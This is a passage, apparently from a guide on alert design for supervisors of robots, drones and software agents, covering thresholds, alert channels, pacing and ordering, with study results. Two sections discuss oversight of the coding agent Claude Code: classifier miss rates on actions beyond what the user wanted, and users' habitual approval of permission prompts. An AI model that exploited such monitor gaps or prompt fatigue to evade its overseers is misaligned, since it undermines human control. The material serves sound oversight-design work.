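Heard and colleagues' participants may also have missed rare signals for reasons other than boredom. Each quiet period lasted only seven and a half minutes and followed a busier one, so participants may have been recovering from the earlier work. In Hunt and colleagues' experiments, participants rated a clip as more demanding if the previous clip had shown slightly more drones, and several described relief when the number dropped. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would affect workload more, but the effect on ratings disappeared after large drops. They suggest that a large change resets people's attention. A supervisor who misses an event just after a burst may therefore be tired or still thinking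 about the burst, and extra tasks to relieve boredom could make that worse.

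## Choosing which events raise an alert and how it is shown

The Wing pilots missed a change in the weather that raised no alert, while viewers of the drone videos received more reports than they could follow. A designer therefore has to decide which events should raise an alert, based on what the supervisor can do about an event, how much harm it could cause and how reliably the software can detect it.

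### A procedure for choosing alerts

A designer can take each class of event in the log through three steps.

1. Drop events that need no decision. Write down what the supervisor could do about the event and what would happen if nobody did anything. If the supervisor has nothing useful to do, the software should record the event and update the display without raising an alert.
2. Rank the remaining events by their consequences and the time left to act.
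3. Set a detection threshold for each class. The threshold is how sure the software must be before it raises an alert.

Here is how the first two steps might work in the river search, with invented figures:

| Event | If nobody acts | Time left | Time to handle | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 reports a person in the water | Rescue comes too late | 3 min | 45 s | 2 min 15 s |
| Drone 3 needs a replacement before its battery runs low | Nobody watches the person it is following | 1 min | 40 s | 20 s |
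| Drone 4 can't find a clear path | One stretch of river stays unsearched | 8 min | 1 min | 7 min |
| Drone 1 flies lower and slower in mist | It searches more slowly but safely | No deadline | No decision needed | No alert |

The supervisor should start with the battery decision, which leaves time for both events, even though the sighting has the worst consequence. Handling the sighting first would take 45 seconds and leave only 15 for the battery decision, which needs 40. The display should therefore put the event that must be started soonest at the top, as long as the supervisor can handle everything in time. When there isn't enough time, consequences should determine which event to leave.

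### Setting the threshold

A detector can raise a false alarm, an alert about a problem that doesn't exist, or miss a real problem. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. When real problems are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1,000 events include five real problems, and compare two settings:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
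|---|---|---|
| Share of real problems detected | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless events that raise an alert | 5% | 1% |
| Alerts about real problems | 4.75 | 4 |
| False alarms | 49.75 | 9.95 |
| Total alerts | about 55 | about 14 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 29% |
| Problems missed | 0.25 | 1 |

With the low threshold, more than nine out of ten alerts are false, because harmless events outnumber real problems 199 to 1. If the 1,000 events arrive over an eight-hour shift, the low threshold produces an alert about every nine minutes, slightly more often than the long-term limit for process plants allows. The high threshold produces one about every 34 minutes but misses one of the five problems.

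The low threshold finds 0.75 more problems but raises about 40 more false alarms, or 53 for each extra problem. It is worth using only if missing a problem is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true for a person in the water but probably not for a drone that has fallen behind schedule, so using a single threshold for all events would be a mistake.

If the software can estimate the probability that a problem is real, the designer can calculate the threshold directly. An alert is worthwhile when

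probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert at any probability above 1%. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. These thresholds work only if the software's probabilities are accurate, so the designer should compare them with what happened in past events.

A second check can improve on both settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A quick filter looks for dangerous actions, and a slower check re-examines only those the filter flags. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of a set of actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the slower check reduced the flags to 0.4% of ordinary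 actions but raised the misses to 17%. If five in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, the slower check would raise the share of correct flags from about 5% to 51%.

The miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Somebody had noticed most of those 52, and the detector may do worse on actions that nobody noticed. A drone could use the same method by taking a closer picture before it reports a person, if the extra seconds don't matter.

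### How false alarms and misses change the response

The calculation assumes that the supervisor checks every alert, but a supervisor who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not check the next one. The detector finds 4.75 of the five problems with the low threshold and four with the high threshold. If false alarms lead the supervisor to ignore more than about 16% of alerts at random with the low threshold, the supervisor will handle fewer real problems than with the high threshold.

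Experiments support the idea that errors reduce trust, although there is little evidence on supervisors of several robots. Bahodi and colleagues describe a driving study by Gupta and colleagues in which frequent early warnings of a skid lowered drivers' confidence more than late warnings did. Gupta and colleagues suggested that drivers took the early warnings as a sign that the system couldn't recognise danger. A correct alert can therefore seem false if the supervisor can't yet see the problem, which is a good reason to show the evidence with the alert. Bahodi and colleagues also describe a study in which 81.3% of people who had seen no failures were willing to help a robot, compared with 59.4% of people who had seen it make two major errors.

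People also judge individual robots by how often they see them fail. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, the software chose at random which robot would go off course, but some participants became wary of a robot that had done so more than once. Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six than when there were three. The robots worked the same way in both cases, but with six, each one went wrong half as often.

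A supervisor who discovers that the software missed an event has reason to watch the robots directly, which takes time. A supervisor who has never seen a miss may stop watching and wait for alerts, and will then have little chance of catching the first problem the software misses.

### Faster responses and a narrower view

Bahodi and colleagues tested whether warnings help people who watch three or six simulated robots. The robots followed planned routes across a map, and every five seconds one began to drift off its route at a 15-degree angle. After six seconds it either returned by itself or stopped. Participants could bring it back sooner by selecting it in a list beside the map and clicking its route. They earned the most points for robots that stayed on course.

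In half the trials, an orange warning icon appeared in the list when a robot drifted, and in the rest, participants had to notice the drift on the map. The researchers recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed results from 21, because one had chosen to watch without intervening. Each participant did all four combinations, spending two and a half minutes on each.

Warnings helped more when participants had more robots to watch. With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of stops from two to zero. Participants also corrected drifting robots about 2.1 seconds sooner on average, a large gain when a robot may stop after six seconds. With three robots, they were about one second faster, and the number of stops did not differ significantly.

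But the warnings also changed where people looked. More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One said it was "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another attended to each warning as it came and lost sight of the other robots. Relying on the warnings was a sensible way to earn points, because one appeared every time a robot drifted, but it would be dangerous on a real system that sometimes misses a problem.

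The evidence for lost awareness comes from interviews, because Bahodi and colleagues did not ask participants where the robots were or what the robots would do next. The event rate never changed, so the study tests how well people spread their attention over more robots, not how warnings work during a burst of events. It also included no false alarms.

Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself. This would probably help, because the supervisor would see a robot's surroundings while reading its warning. Bahodi and colleagues recommend a similar change, but they haven't tested it.

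### Showing details only when a robot is unsure

How much to show with an alert is a separate decision. In the drone display that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned, the larger box of details appeared only when the software's confidence fell below a threshold. Otherwise, the supervisor saw only the short label and a coloured border around the drone's panel, and had to look at the video to check the report.

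This reduces reading, but it also removes the evidence when the software makes an error without flagging it as doubtful. Only two of seven experienced viewers detected the false report of mist, which had no box because the software gave it high confidence. A box might not have exposed the error either, because crowd workers who saw boxes in a similar mission did no better.

An invented example shows how many errors such a filter can hide. Suppose drones make 900 reports with high confidence, of which 5% (45) are wrong, and 100 with low confidence, of which 40% (40) are wrong.

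| | Reports | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, details hidden | 900 | 45 |
| Unsure, details shown | 100 | 40 |

The filter removes 90% of the detailed reading, but it also hides the details of more than half the errors, because confident reports, though much less likely to be wrong, are nine times as common as the others. The software's confidence is also least reliable in conditions that are new to it, such as a new kind of weather, where it may make the same error on every drone.

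The display should show the evidence for any report that could lead to a serious or irreversible action, however confident the software is. This still keeps most of the saving. Somebody can check a random sample of the rest after the mission. In this example, checking 45 of the 900 confident reports would give a 90% chance of finding at least one error. More errors than expected would mean that the software is overconfident and that the threshold should change.

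### Detecting and ranking events in SAGE

The SAGE display chose and ranked events for people supervising 14 ground robots. *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators*, by Crossman, Marinier and Olson, describes how Team Michigan used it in a 2010 robot competition in Adelaide, Australia. Each team had to map an unfamiliar area and deal with dangerous objects, using at most two human supervisors, who lost points for interacting with their systems.

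The developers began with what the supervisors needed to know and listed the types of event that mattered, such as a robot finding a dangerous object. Some events came directly from the robots' messages. The software had to infer others by combining reports, such as a civilian coming too close to a dangerous object.

A map of the whole team always filled at least half the screen. When the software detected an event, a panel opened at the side with a suitable view of it. A newly found object appeared with its surroundings, while a robot starting to disarm something appeared in close-up from behind. High-priority events went to the top. Up to four panels could show high- or medium-priority events, but only two could show low-priority ones. The software also merged repeated reports of the same object, which removed 46 of the 156 events that could have been duplicates.

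The team's log shows how often events reached the screen. These are the totals for the three phases of the competition:

| Priority | Events after merging | Shown | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 128 | 100% |
| Medium | 78 | 45 | 58% |
| Low | 110 | 66 | 60% |

The rules protected high-priority events but gave medium-priority events no visible advantage over low-priority ones. Crossman and colleagues explain that an event was not shown only when events of the same or higher priority had filled the available panels, so the medium-priority events may have come at busier moments. A ranking gives a supervisor little help when most events are in the top class, as in the second phase, where 68 of the 85 events had high priority.

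SAGE also had trouble with events that kept changing. The software that gave robots their tasks sometimes assigned and withdrew the same task in quick succession, so panels appeared and vanished before anyone could use them.

Team Michigan won, with more robots per person than any other team. The win shows that two people could supervise 14 robots in that competition using the whole system, but not how much SAGE contributed. SAGE was one of four displays, and the other three contained all the information the supervisors needed. The supervisors also divided the work by task, with one correcting the map while the other directed the robots. Crossman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare results with and without SAGE in the competition, although team members and judges found it helpful.

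The log also does not show what anyone noticed. In the second phase, moving threats disabled two robots even though every high-priority event appeared on the screen. In the third phase, the supervisors had to control the robots almost entirely by hand, and no team did well.

### Sight, sound and touch

A panel at the side of a screen helps only if the supervisor looks at it. Sounds and vibrations can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, but they carry less detail.

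| Channel | Useful for | Weakness in a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Details, locations and information that stays until somebody reads it | The supervisor may be looking at another robot |
| Auditory | Urgent events, wherever the supervisor is looking | Sounds can mask one another or a radio call, and spoken messages take time |
| Tactile | Direction, or a signal in a noisy room | The supervisor has to learn the code and can distinguish only a few patterns |

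The psychologist Christopher Wickens theorized that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, so someone watching four video feeds may notice a vibration more easily than a fifth thing on the screen. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch improved performance most under high workload. They also cite an experiment comparing seven combinations of sight, sound and touch, in which drivers took over control best when they received all three. But taking over one car is a single, familiar response, while a supervisor of several robots also has to know which robot needs help and why.

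Wang and colleagues also gave a vibrating vest to the 18 participants in their experiment with a simulated car and drone at Cranfield University in England. The vest has 40 small motors. The hazards were nearly simultaneous, and each caused a one-second vibration at a point that matched its direction. For the drone, vibrations on the back of the vest showed the compass direction and vibrations on the front showed the height. In pilot tests, vibrations that swept across the body worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers used single points.

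Everyone tried the screens alone, the vest alone with the screens off, and both together. The table gives the average SART totals, with higher values for better self-rated awareness:

| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Wang and colleagues report the size of these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Compared with screens alone, g was 0.77 for the vest alone and 0.80 for the vest and screens together. On SART's questions about understanding, scores were better with both than with screens alone (g = 0.86), but scores with the vest alone did not differ significantly from those with screens alone.

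These large effects are in participants' ratings of their own awareness. With the screens off, participants could see nothing of the surroundings, yet they rated their awareness higher than when they had four camera views. For the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of how demanding the situation was. The vest may have made the task feel easier without improving participants' actual awareness.

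Participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards. Scores for those answers would have been a much better test, but the published results include only the ratings.

The vest also had an advantage in the comparison because the simulator used the location of every hazard to trigger the right vibration, whereas people with screens alone had to find the hazards themselves in the camera pictures. A marker on the screen, triggered the same way, might have helped just as much. The vest never gave a false alarm, and a one-second sound announced the start of the hazards in every condition, so the experiment can't show which channel attracts attention best.

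Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The study had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed, so the vest may still add workload.

For now, a reasonable design is to use sound or vibration only for the few events that need a decision within seconds, and to show on the screen which robot is involved, the reason for the alert and the deadline. If every event made a sound, sound would be less effective at drawing attention to the urgent ones.

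### Permission prompts for software agents

A software agent such as Claude Code can ask its supervisor for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each permission prompt is an alert that requires a decision, and there can be hundreds in a session.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier account of the same feature gave 93%. People could approve this many prompts even if they were checking each one, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, someone who checks perfectly will approve 99.5% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else.

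More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit, but habit can't be the only cause, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may not have understood the command. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, testers who had seen many prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published these figures to support its own alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

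Independent research supports this, though it also has weaknesses. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of those actions may have been harmless. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger evidently isn't enough to make people check.

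In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months as they reviewed code written by agents. Reviewing code is a different task from approving commands, but the study shows how checking changes with experience. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

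Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

People can also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the effect of an action clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often skipping prompts or using unclear ones causes harm.

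A prompt should therefore show the command, what it will change, and whether the user can undo it. Dropping prompts that need no decision saves the user more attention. In its automatic mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the project's own files without asking, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. The two-stage detector checks riskier actions. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

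## Choosing when each alert is shown

Once a designer has decided which events raise an alert, the software can pace the alerts by showing each one immediately, delaying it, or moving it ahead of others. Alert pacing doesn't reduce the total work in a burst, but it affects which event waits and what the supervisor is doing when the next alert appears.

### Four ways to time an interruption

Suppose that someone is guiding a drone while eight software agents search for information that could affect its mission. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, uses this example to distinguish four ways in which the agents could interrupt:

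- **Immediate.** An agent interrupts as soon as it finds something, and the person has to stop and deal with it.
- **Negotiated.** The agent announces that it has found something, and the person decides when to look.
- **Mediated.** Other software holds the message until it judges the moment suitable.
- **Scheduled.** Messages appear only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared the four methods on 36 people, mostly students, who played a video game in which they caught people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce at three different places within 13.7 seconds, and 59 people jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute trial. Each trial also included 80 small matching tasks, in which the player chose between two shapes by colour or by form. A matching task covered the whole game, which kept running out of sight. Players were told to treat both tasks as equally important.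 They all practised for about an hour before the trials.

Negotiated interruption gave the best results overall. One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruption, 46 with immediate, 46 with mediated and 39 with scheduled. Across the group, the differences in jumpers saved were statistically significant between all pairs of methods except immediate and mediated.

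Negotiation delayed the matching tasks, because players put them off while the game was busy. With immediate interruption, players finished the matching tasks about as promptly as when they had no game to play, but they saved fewer jumpers and made more matching mistakes. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best general method, but that immediate interruption is better when small delays are critical.

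Mediated interruption was meant to protect the game, but surprisingly, players saved no more jumpers with it than with immediate interruption. The software's rule may explain this. It counted the jumpers on the screen and showed matching tasks at once if there were none or one. If there were four or more, it held the tasks until more than six were waiting. A new task arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, so a player who stayed busy would get seven tasks together after about 24 seconds, at the hardest point in the game. The schedule, which released tasks every 25 seconds, produced batches of about the same size. Limiting the queue is sensible, but in a long burst the limit can cause a large batch to arrive while the supervisor is still busy.

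Players also didn't know that the software was holding anything back under the mediated and scheduled methods, whereas under negotiation a 150-millisecond flash announced each new task. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the announcement from that of the choice.

The matching task was unrelated to the game and could wait without harm, but a drone's alert may concern the mission it interrupts. A supervisor who can postpone an alert needs to know the risk of waiting, so a flash alone isn't enough. A message such as "Drone 3, battery, 20 seconds" is short enough to read without leaving the current task.

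### Breaks between subtasks, and batches

A supervisor has less to remember when interrupted at the end of a step than in the middle of one. McFarlane describes an airline crew in Detroit who were partway through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about wind. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps wrongly set, and crashed. If the call had come after they finished the checklist, they would not have had to remember to return to it.

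Software can also look for such moments. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports initial results in which people resumed their main task significantly faster when software coordinated the interruptions. However, a supervisor also needs to see each held alert before its deadline.

Much of the research on showing alerts at breaks in a task comes from office work, where software might hold a chat message until somebody finishes a paragraph. Research on phones often looks at delivering notifications in batches, which may arrive a few times a day. In both settings, delaying most messages does little harm, and the document on the screen doesn't change in the meantime, whereas a drone keeps flying while its alert is held.

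The benefit of finishing a step first probably carries over to supervision, since it depends on human memory rather than on the kind of work. The waiting times do not carry over, because a supervisor in the middle of a burst has no quiet period to wait for. The only natural break may be the moment between sending a command to one robot and selecting the next. Holding an alert until then delays it by a few seconds if each event takes a few seconds, but could delay it by a minute if the supervisor is steering a robot by hand.

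Of the studies covered here, McFarlane's 25-second schedule comes closest to testing batches of alerts, and it worked badly on a task that couldn't be paused. Batches are better suited to events without a close deadline, such as a drone running slightly late.

### How long an alert can wait

The order in which alerts are shown can make a large difference. For example, five events arrive at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds. Each takes the supervisor 6 seconds to read, and the supervisor must understand the fifth by second 22.

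| Event | Arrives (s) | Finished in arrival order (s) | Finished if the fifth is shown next (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 9 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

In arrival order, the supervisor finishes the fifth event eight seconds late. If the software shows it right after the second event, the supervisor finishes it four seconds before its deadline, but finishes the third and fourth events six seconds later than in arrival order. The average time from arrival to finish is 12 seconds in both orders. The change is worthwhile if the third and fourth events can wait until seconds 24 and 30. If the third were due by second 20, the software would have to show it before the second event. Otherwise, the supervisor would finish the first two events at second 12 and could finish the next two only at seconds 18 and 24, so either the third event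 or the fifth, which is due at second 22, would be late.

The example also depends on the fifth event arriving just as the supervisor finishes the second. If it arrived at second 13 instead, the supervisor would already have started the third event. Finishing the third first would delay completion of the fifth until second 24, so the software would have to interrupt the third to meet the same deadline. The supervisor would then finish the fifth at second 19, but might have to reread the third from the beginning.

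A designer can work out in advance how long each alert can wait. The supervisor has to read the alert and act on it before the deadline, so

longest hold = time left when the alert arrives − reading time − action time − safety margin.

The hold includes all waiting, whether the software deliberately delays the alert or the supervisor is busy. The fifth event arrives with ten seconds left, and reading its alert takes six, so the alert can wait four seconds if the supervisor only has to understand it and there is no margin. If the supervisor also has to send a command by second 22, and this takes three seconds, the longest hold is one second. If the command takes five seconds, the longest hold is −1 second, which means even an immediate alert comes too late. The designer then needs earlier detection, a shorter message, or software that can take the first step itself.

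Average reading times are unsafe in this formula because many events take longer than average to read. If one reading in ten takes nine seconds or more, the designer should use nine seconds. The fifth event is then held for one second, even when it requires no action.

The same limit determines how often batches can come. An event that just misses a batch waits for the full interval, and then for the supervisor to read whatever comes before it in the next one:

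batch interval + time spent on earlier events in the batch ≤ longest hold.

In the river search, the report of a person in the water could wait up to 2 minutes 15 seconds. If three other events, each taking 20 seconds, might come before it, batches could be at most 75 seconds apart. The battery decision could wait only 20 seconds, so even a batch every 25 seconds would be too slow. The longest hold is a limit for cases where something more urgent must be shown first, and without such a case it would not be sensible to delay a report of a person in the water.

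### Which event to show next

First come, first served is the simplest order and the easiest for a supervisor to predict, but it ignores both deadlines and handling times.

Shortest job first reduces the average wait. Suppose three requests arrive together and take 60, 10 and 20 seconds. In that order, the supervisor finishes them after 60, 70 and 90 seconds, an average of 73 seconds. With the shortest first, the supervisor finishes them after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, an average of 43. However, the 60-second request now comes last, and if short requests keep arriving, the supervisor may never reach it.

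If all the events are already waiting and the supervisor can finish them all in time, handling them in order of deadline, nearest first, will meet every deadline. If some other order meets every deadline, it must place at least one event directly before another with a nearer deadline, and these two can be swapped. The event with the nearer deadline then finishes earlier than before. The other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was by the nearer deadline and so is also by the later one. Repeating such swaps puts all the events in order of deadline without making any of them late.

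Sorting by latest start gave the right order in the river search, but it can fail. Suppose event A takes 5 seconds and is due in 20, while event B takes 20 seconds and is due in 25. A can start as late as second 15 and B only as late as second 5, so B would go first. The supervisor would finish B at second 20 and A at second 25, five seconds late. A supervisor who works in order of deadline would finish A at second 5 and B at second 25, both on time. A display should therefore sort by deadline and use the latest start to show when an event is about to become impossible to handle in time.

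These calculations leave out the effort of following an order set by someone else. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested that effort in two experiments with simulated search robots that broke down and signalled for help. Participants looked for victims through the robots' cameras, marked them on a map and steered failed robots to their next waypoint.

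In one experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots for 15 minutes under three conditions: no alarms, a panel showing every failed robot, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order shouldn't have mattered. People found as many victims in each condition, but when they could see every alarm, they were quicker to select a robot with a victim in view. Their delays totaled 1,303 seconds with the full panel, compared with 1,548 with one alarm at a time and 1,559 with no alarms.

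The other experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, which took different times to repair. Another 30 people tried free choice from the full panel, one alarm at a time in order of arrival, and one alarm at a time with the shortest expected repair first:

| | Free choice | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
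| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

The times in the last row appear to be totals for a session. People with free choice repaired significantly more robots than those who took alarms in order of arrival, and marked victims faster. They also missed the most victims and reported the most frustration. The number of victims found did not differ significantly between the orders. Free choice was not clearly better overall, because the instructions made victims the main task and repairs secondary.

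Lewis and colleagues treat faster marking of victims as a sign of better situation awareness, as Lewis and Sycara treated accurate marking. They suggest that people lose awareness when software sends them to a robot they didn't choose. The experiment with eight robots fits this explanation. In the experiment with six, however, people with the full panel took longest to mark a victim after selecting the robot, at 17.6 seconds compared with 14.9 without alarms. A summary table in the same paper gives the opposite result.

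The advantages of free choice may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people could see the whole team. When the software chose the order, it hid every other alarm until the person had dealt with the current one. A display that recommends a robot while keeping the other alarms visible might do better than either. Lewis and colleagues tested neither that kind of display nor a nearest-deadline-first order, and their robots had no individual deadlines.

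### Recommending a robot or choosing it for the supervisor

A later version of the maze experiment, in which people sent robots to collect objects, did include recommendations. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) modelled the task from the behaviour of 16 people, then used the model to search for the best order for helping eight robots. This produced a list of priorities for each minute. Near the end, for instance, sending more robots into the maze had low priority. People had often done this too late to get the robots out again. The model predicted that following the list would raise the average score by nearly three points.

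Twelve new people then tried three displays. One let them choose the robot, another highlighted the recommended robots, and the third had only a "Next" button and let the software choose.

The average score was lowest when the software chose the robot, but the scores did not differ significantly. People also spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the software chose than when they chose for themselves. That is roughly a tenth of the 16 seconds or so that an interaction with one of eight robots took in the earlier maze experiment. Crandall and colleagues attribute the extra time to people working out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. Someone who picks a robot usually has a reason, so they already know something about its problem.

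People reported a lower workload when the software chose for them, but eight of the 12 liked this display least, and eight liked the highlighted recommendations best. Several said that the highlighting had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Still, participants' choices matched the recommendations only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw no recommendations and 30% for random choices.

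The study doesn't show that the three displays are equally good. With only 12 people, it could easily have missed a useful difference in scores. Its statistical test also seems to have treated the 36 sessions as coming from 36 different people, which loses much of the advantage of testing everyone on all three displays.

Between the two studies, a computer upgrade introduced a more sensitive mouse wheel, which cut the visual search time from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's prediction inaccurate. The researchers corrected for this, but the prediction was still too optimistic until they also added the extra time that people spent on robots chosen by the software. A designer who calculates an order of service should measure handling times again with the new order in use, because the order can change them.

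For supervision, this favours highlighting one event and leaving the rest in view. The display should also give the reason for the recommendation, such as "drone 3 first: 20 seconds left to choose a replacement". The supervisor then learns some of what they would have learned by choosing the event themselves, though neither research group tested whether giving the reason saves time.

### The cost of switching to another task

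Supervisors also have work that doesn't involve watching robots, such as writing to colleagues. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, had 39 people watch recorded video from either four or nine robots and report any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. Everyone did this for two minutes without interruptions, two minutes with related interruptions (answering questions about a robot that might be faulty) and two minutes with unrelated ones (copying out a short message).

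People reported higher workload when they were interrupted, and unrelated interruptions raised it most. They also found it harder to switch to the messages and to resume watching afterwards. With nine robots, however, the increase in workload from related interruptions was not statistically significant.

Performance depended strongly on the number of robots, but interruptions had no significant effect on the share of faults that people reported or on how quickly they reported them. If a robot failed during an interruption, however, response time was measured only from when the person went back to watching, so it left out the main delay that interruptions could cause. For example, if a robot stops two seconds into a 20-second interruption and the supervisor reports it five seconds after returning, the robot has been stuck for 23 seconds, but the recorded response time is five seconds.

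Dahiya and colleagues deliberately excluded this time so that time spent on the other task wouldn't count as slow monitoring. Their measure can show whether people are slower after they return from that task, and on this evidence they weren't. A designer who wants to know how long a robot waits for help would need to measure from the moment the fault begins.

Two features of the task may also have made the interruptions easier to cope with. A person could recognise a fault from a few seconds of video, without remembering what the robot had been doing. The interruptions began with a notification that people clicked, so they may have been able to finish reporting a fault before clicking, as in McFarlane's negotiated method.

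Dahiya and colleagues suggest postponing unrelated work until the monitoring task ends, which seems sensible for a short mission. On an eight-hour shift, the supervisor needs to answer messages sooner, so the software could hold them until no robot has a decision pending.

### Warning of overload and advising delays

Rather than delaying alerts, software can help supervisors to move the work itself. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested scheduling aids on 12 people, nine of them in the US Air Force or an officer training programme. Each person supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that had to attack 19 targets at set times. The aids were:

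- a table of arrival times and deadlines;
- a coloured timeline of the same information;
- the timeline with warnings of coming overload, and advice on which target to postpone;
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons, unless the person stopped it.

Only three people used each aid. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan, such as a new target or a failed aircraft, and the other with 13. In the busier session, two or three changes sometimes came within 60 seconds.

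In the quieter session, scores did not differ significantly between the aids. In the busier one, the average score was lowest with the aid that warned of overload, and significantly lower than with the aid that had automatic firing. Scores with the table and the plain timeline did not differ significantly from those with automatic firing.

The warnings were meant to prevent overload, but they gave people another problem to solve. Someone who wanted to postpone a target had to request permission, and late requests were less likely to succeed. People with the warnings made more requests than people without them, and often kept trying for one delay while other aircraft needed attention. Following the advice always removed one conflict but sometimes created another. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the highlighted warnings led people to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should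 have dealt with the next few minutes.

The timeline also drew attention away from the map. Several people who used it, with or without warnings, flew aircraft straight through areas where the aircraft came under fire. People with the plain table looked at the map more often because they had to keep comparing the table's times with a clock on the map screen.

Mitchell and colleagues also divided up the time that aircraft spent waiting for help. In the busier session, they attributed 72% of it to poor situation awareness and only 11% to waiting while the supervisor finished with another aircraft. If this is right, helping aircraft in a better order would remove only a small part of the delay, because for most of it the supervisor didn't know that an aircraft needed help. But the researchers calculated the 72% by subtracting the time spent giving commands and the time in the queue from the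 total, so it may include delays with other causes. The finding supports making waiting events visible as well as sorting them.

People attacked seven wrong targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session. Those with automatic firing or the plain table appeared to make more of these mistakes than the others, but the numbers are too small to compare the aids properly. Still, an aid that saves time on routine actions can also carry out an outdated order.

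Only three people used each aid, so even the poor result for overload warnings is just suggestive. Still, it is a reason to warn only about overload expected in the next minute or two, and to include in each warning one action that the supervisor can take at once. If the remedy is harmless, such as having a drone hold its position, the software can apply it without asking and show that it has done so, which leaves the supervisor one fewer decision during the burst.

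## Summarising events and helping the supervisor catch up

Pacing messages changes when the supervisor reads them, but not how many there are. If each message takes five seconds to read, twelve take a minute. A three-line summary might take 15 seconds, but it only helps if it keeps the facts the supervisor needs. A supervisor returning from a phone call needs a similar summary of what the drones did in the meantime.

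### Turning twelve messages into three lines

Software summarises a burst of events by merging repeated reports of the same event, grouping events with a common cause and ordering the groups by deadline. It then lists what each robot did and why, and links each line to the original messages and pictures.

In this invented burst, four drones send twelve messages in 45 seconds:

| No. | Time | Drone | Message |
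|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:26:00 | 1 | Mist, 92% confidence |
| 2 | 14:26:02 | 1 | Flying lower; slowing from 8 to 4 metres a second |
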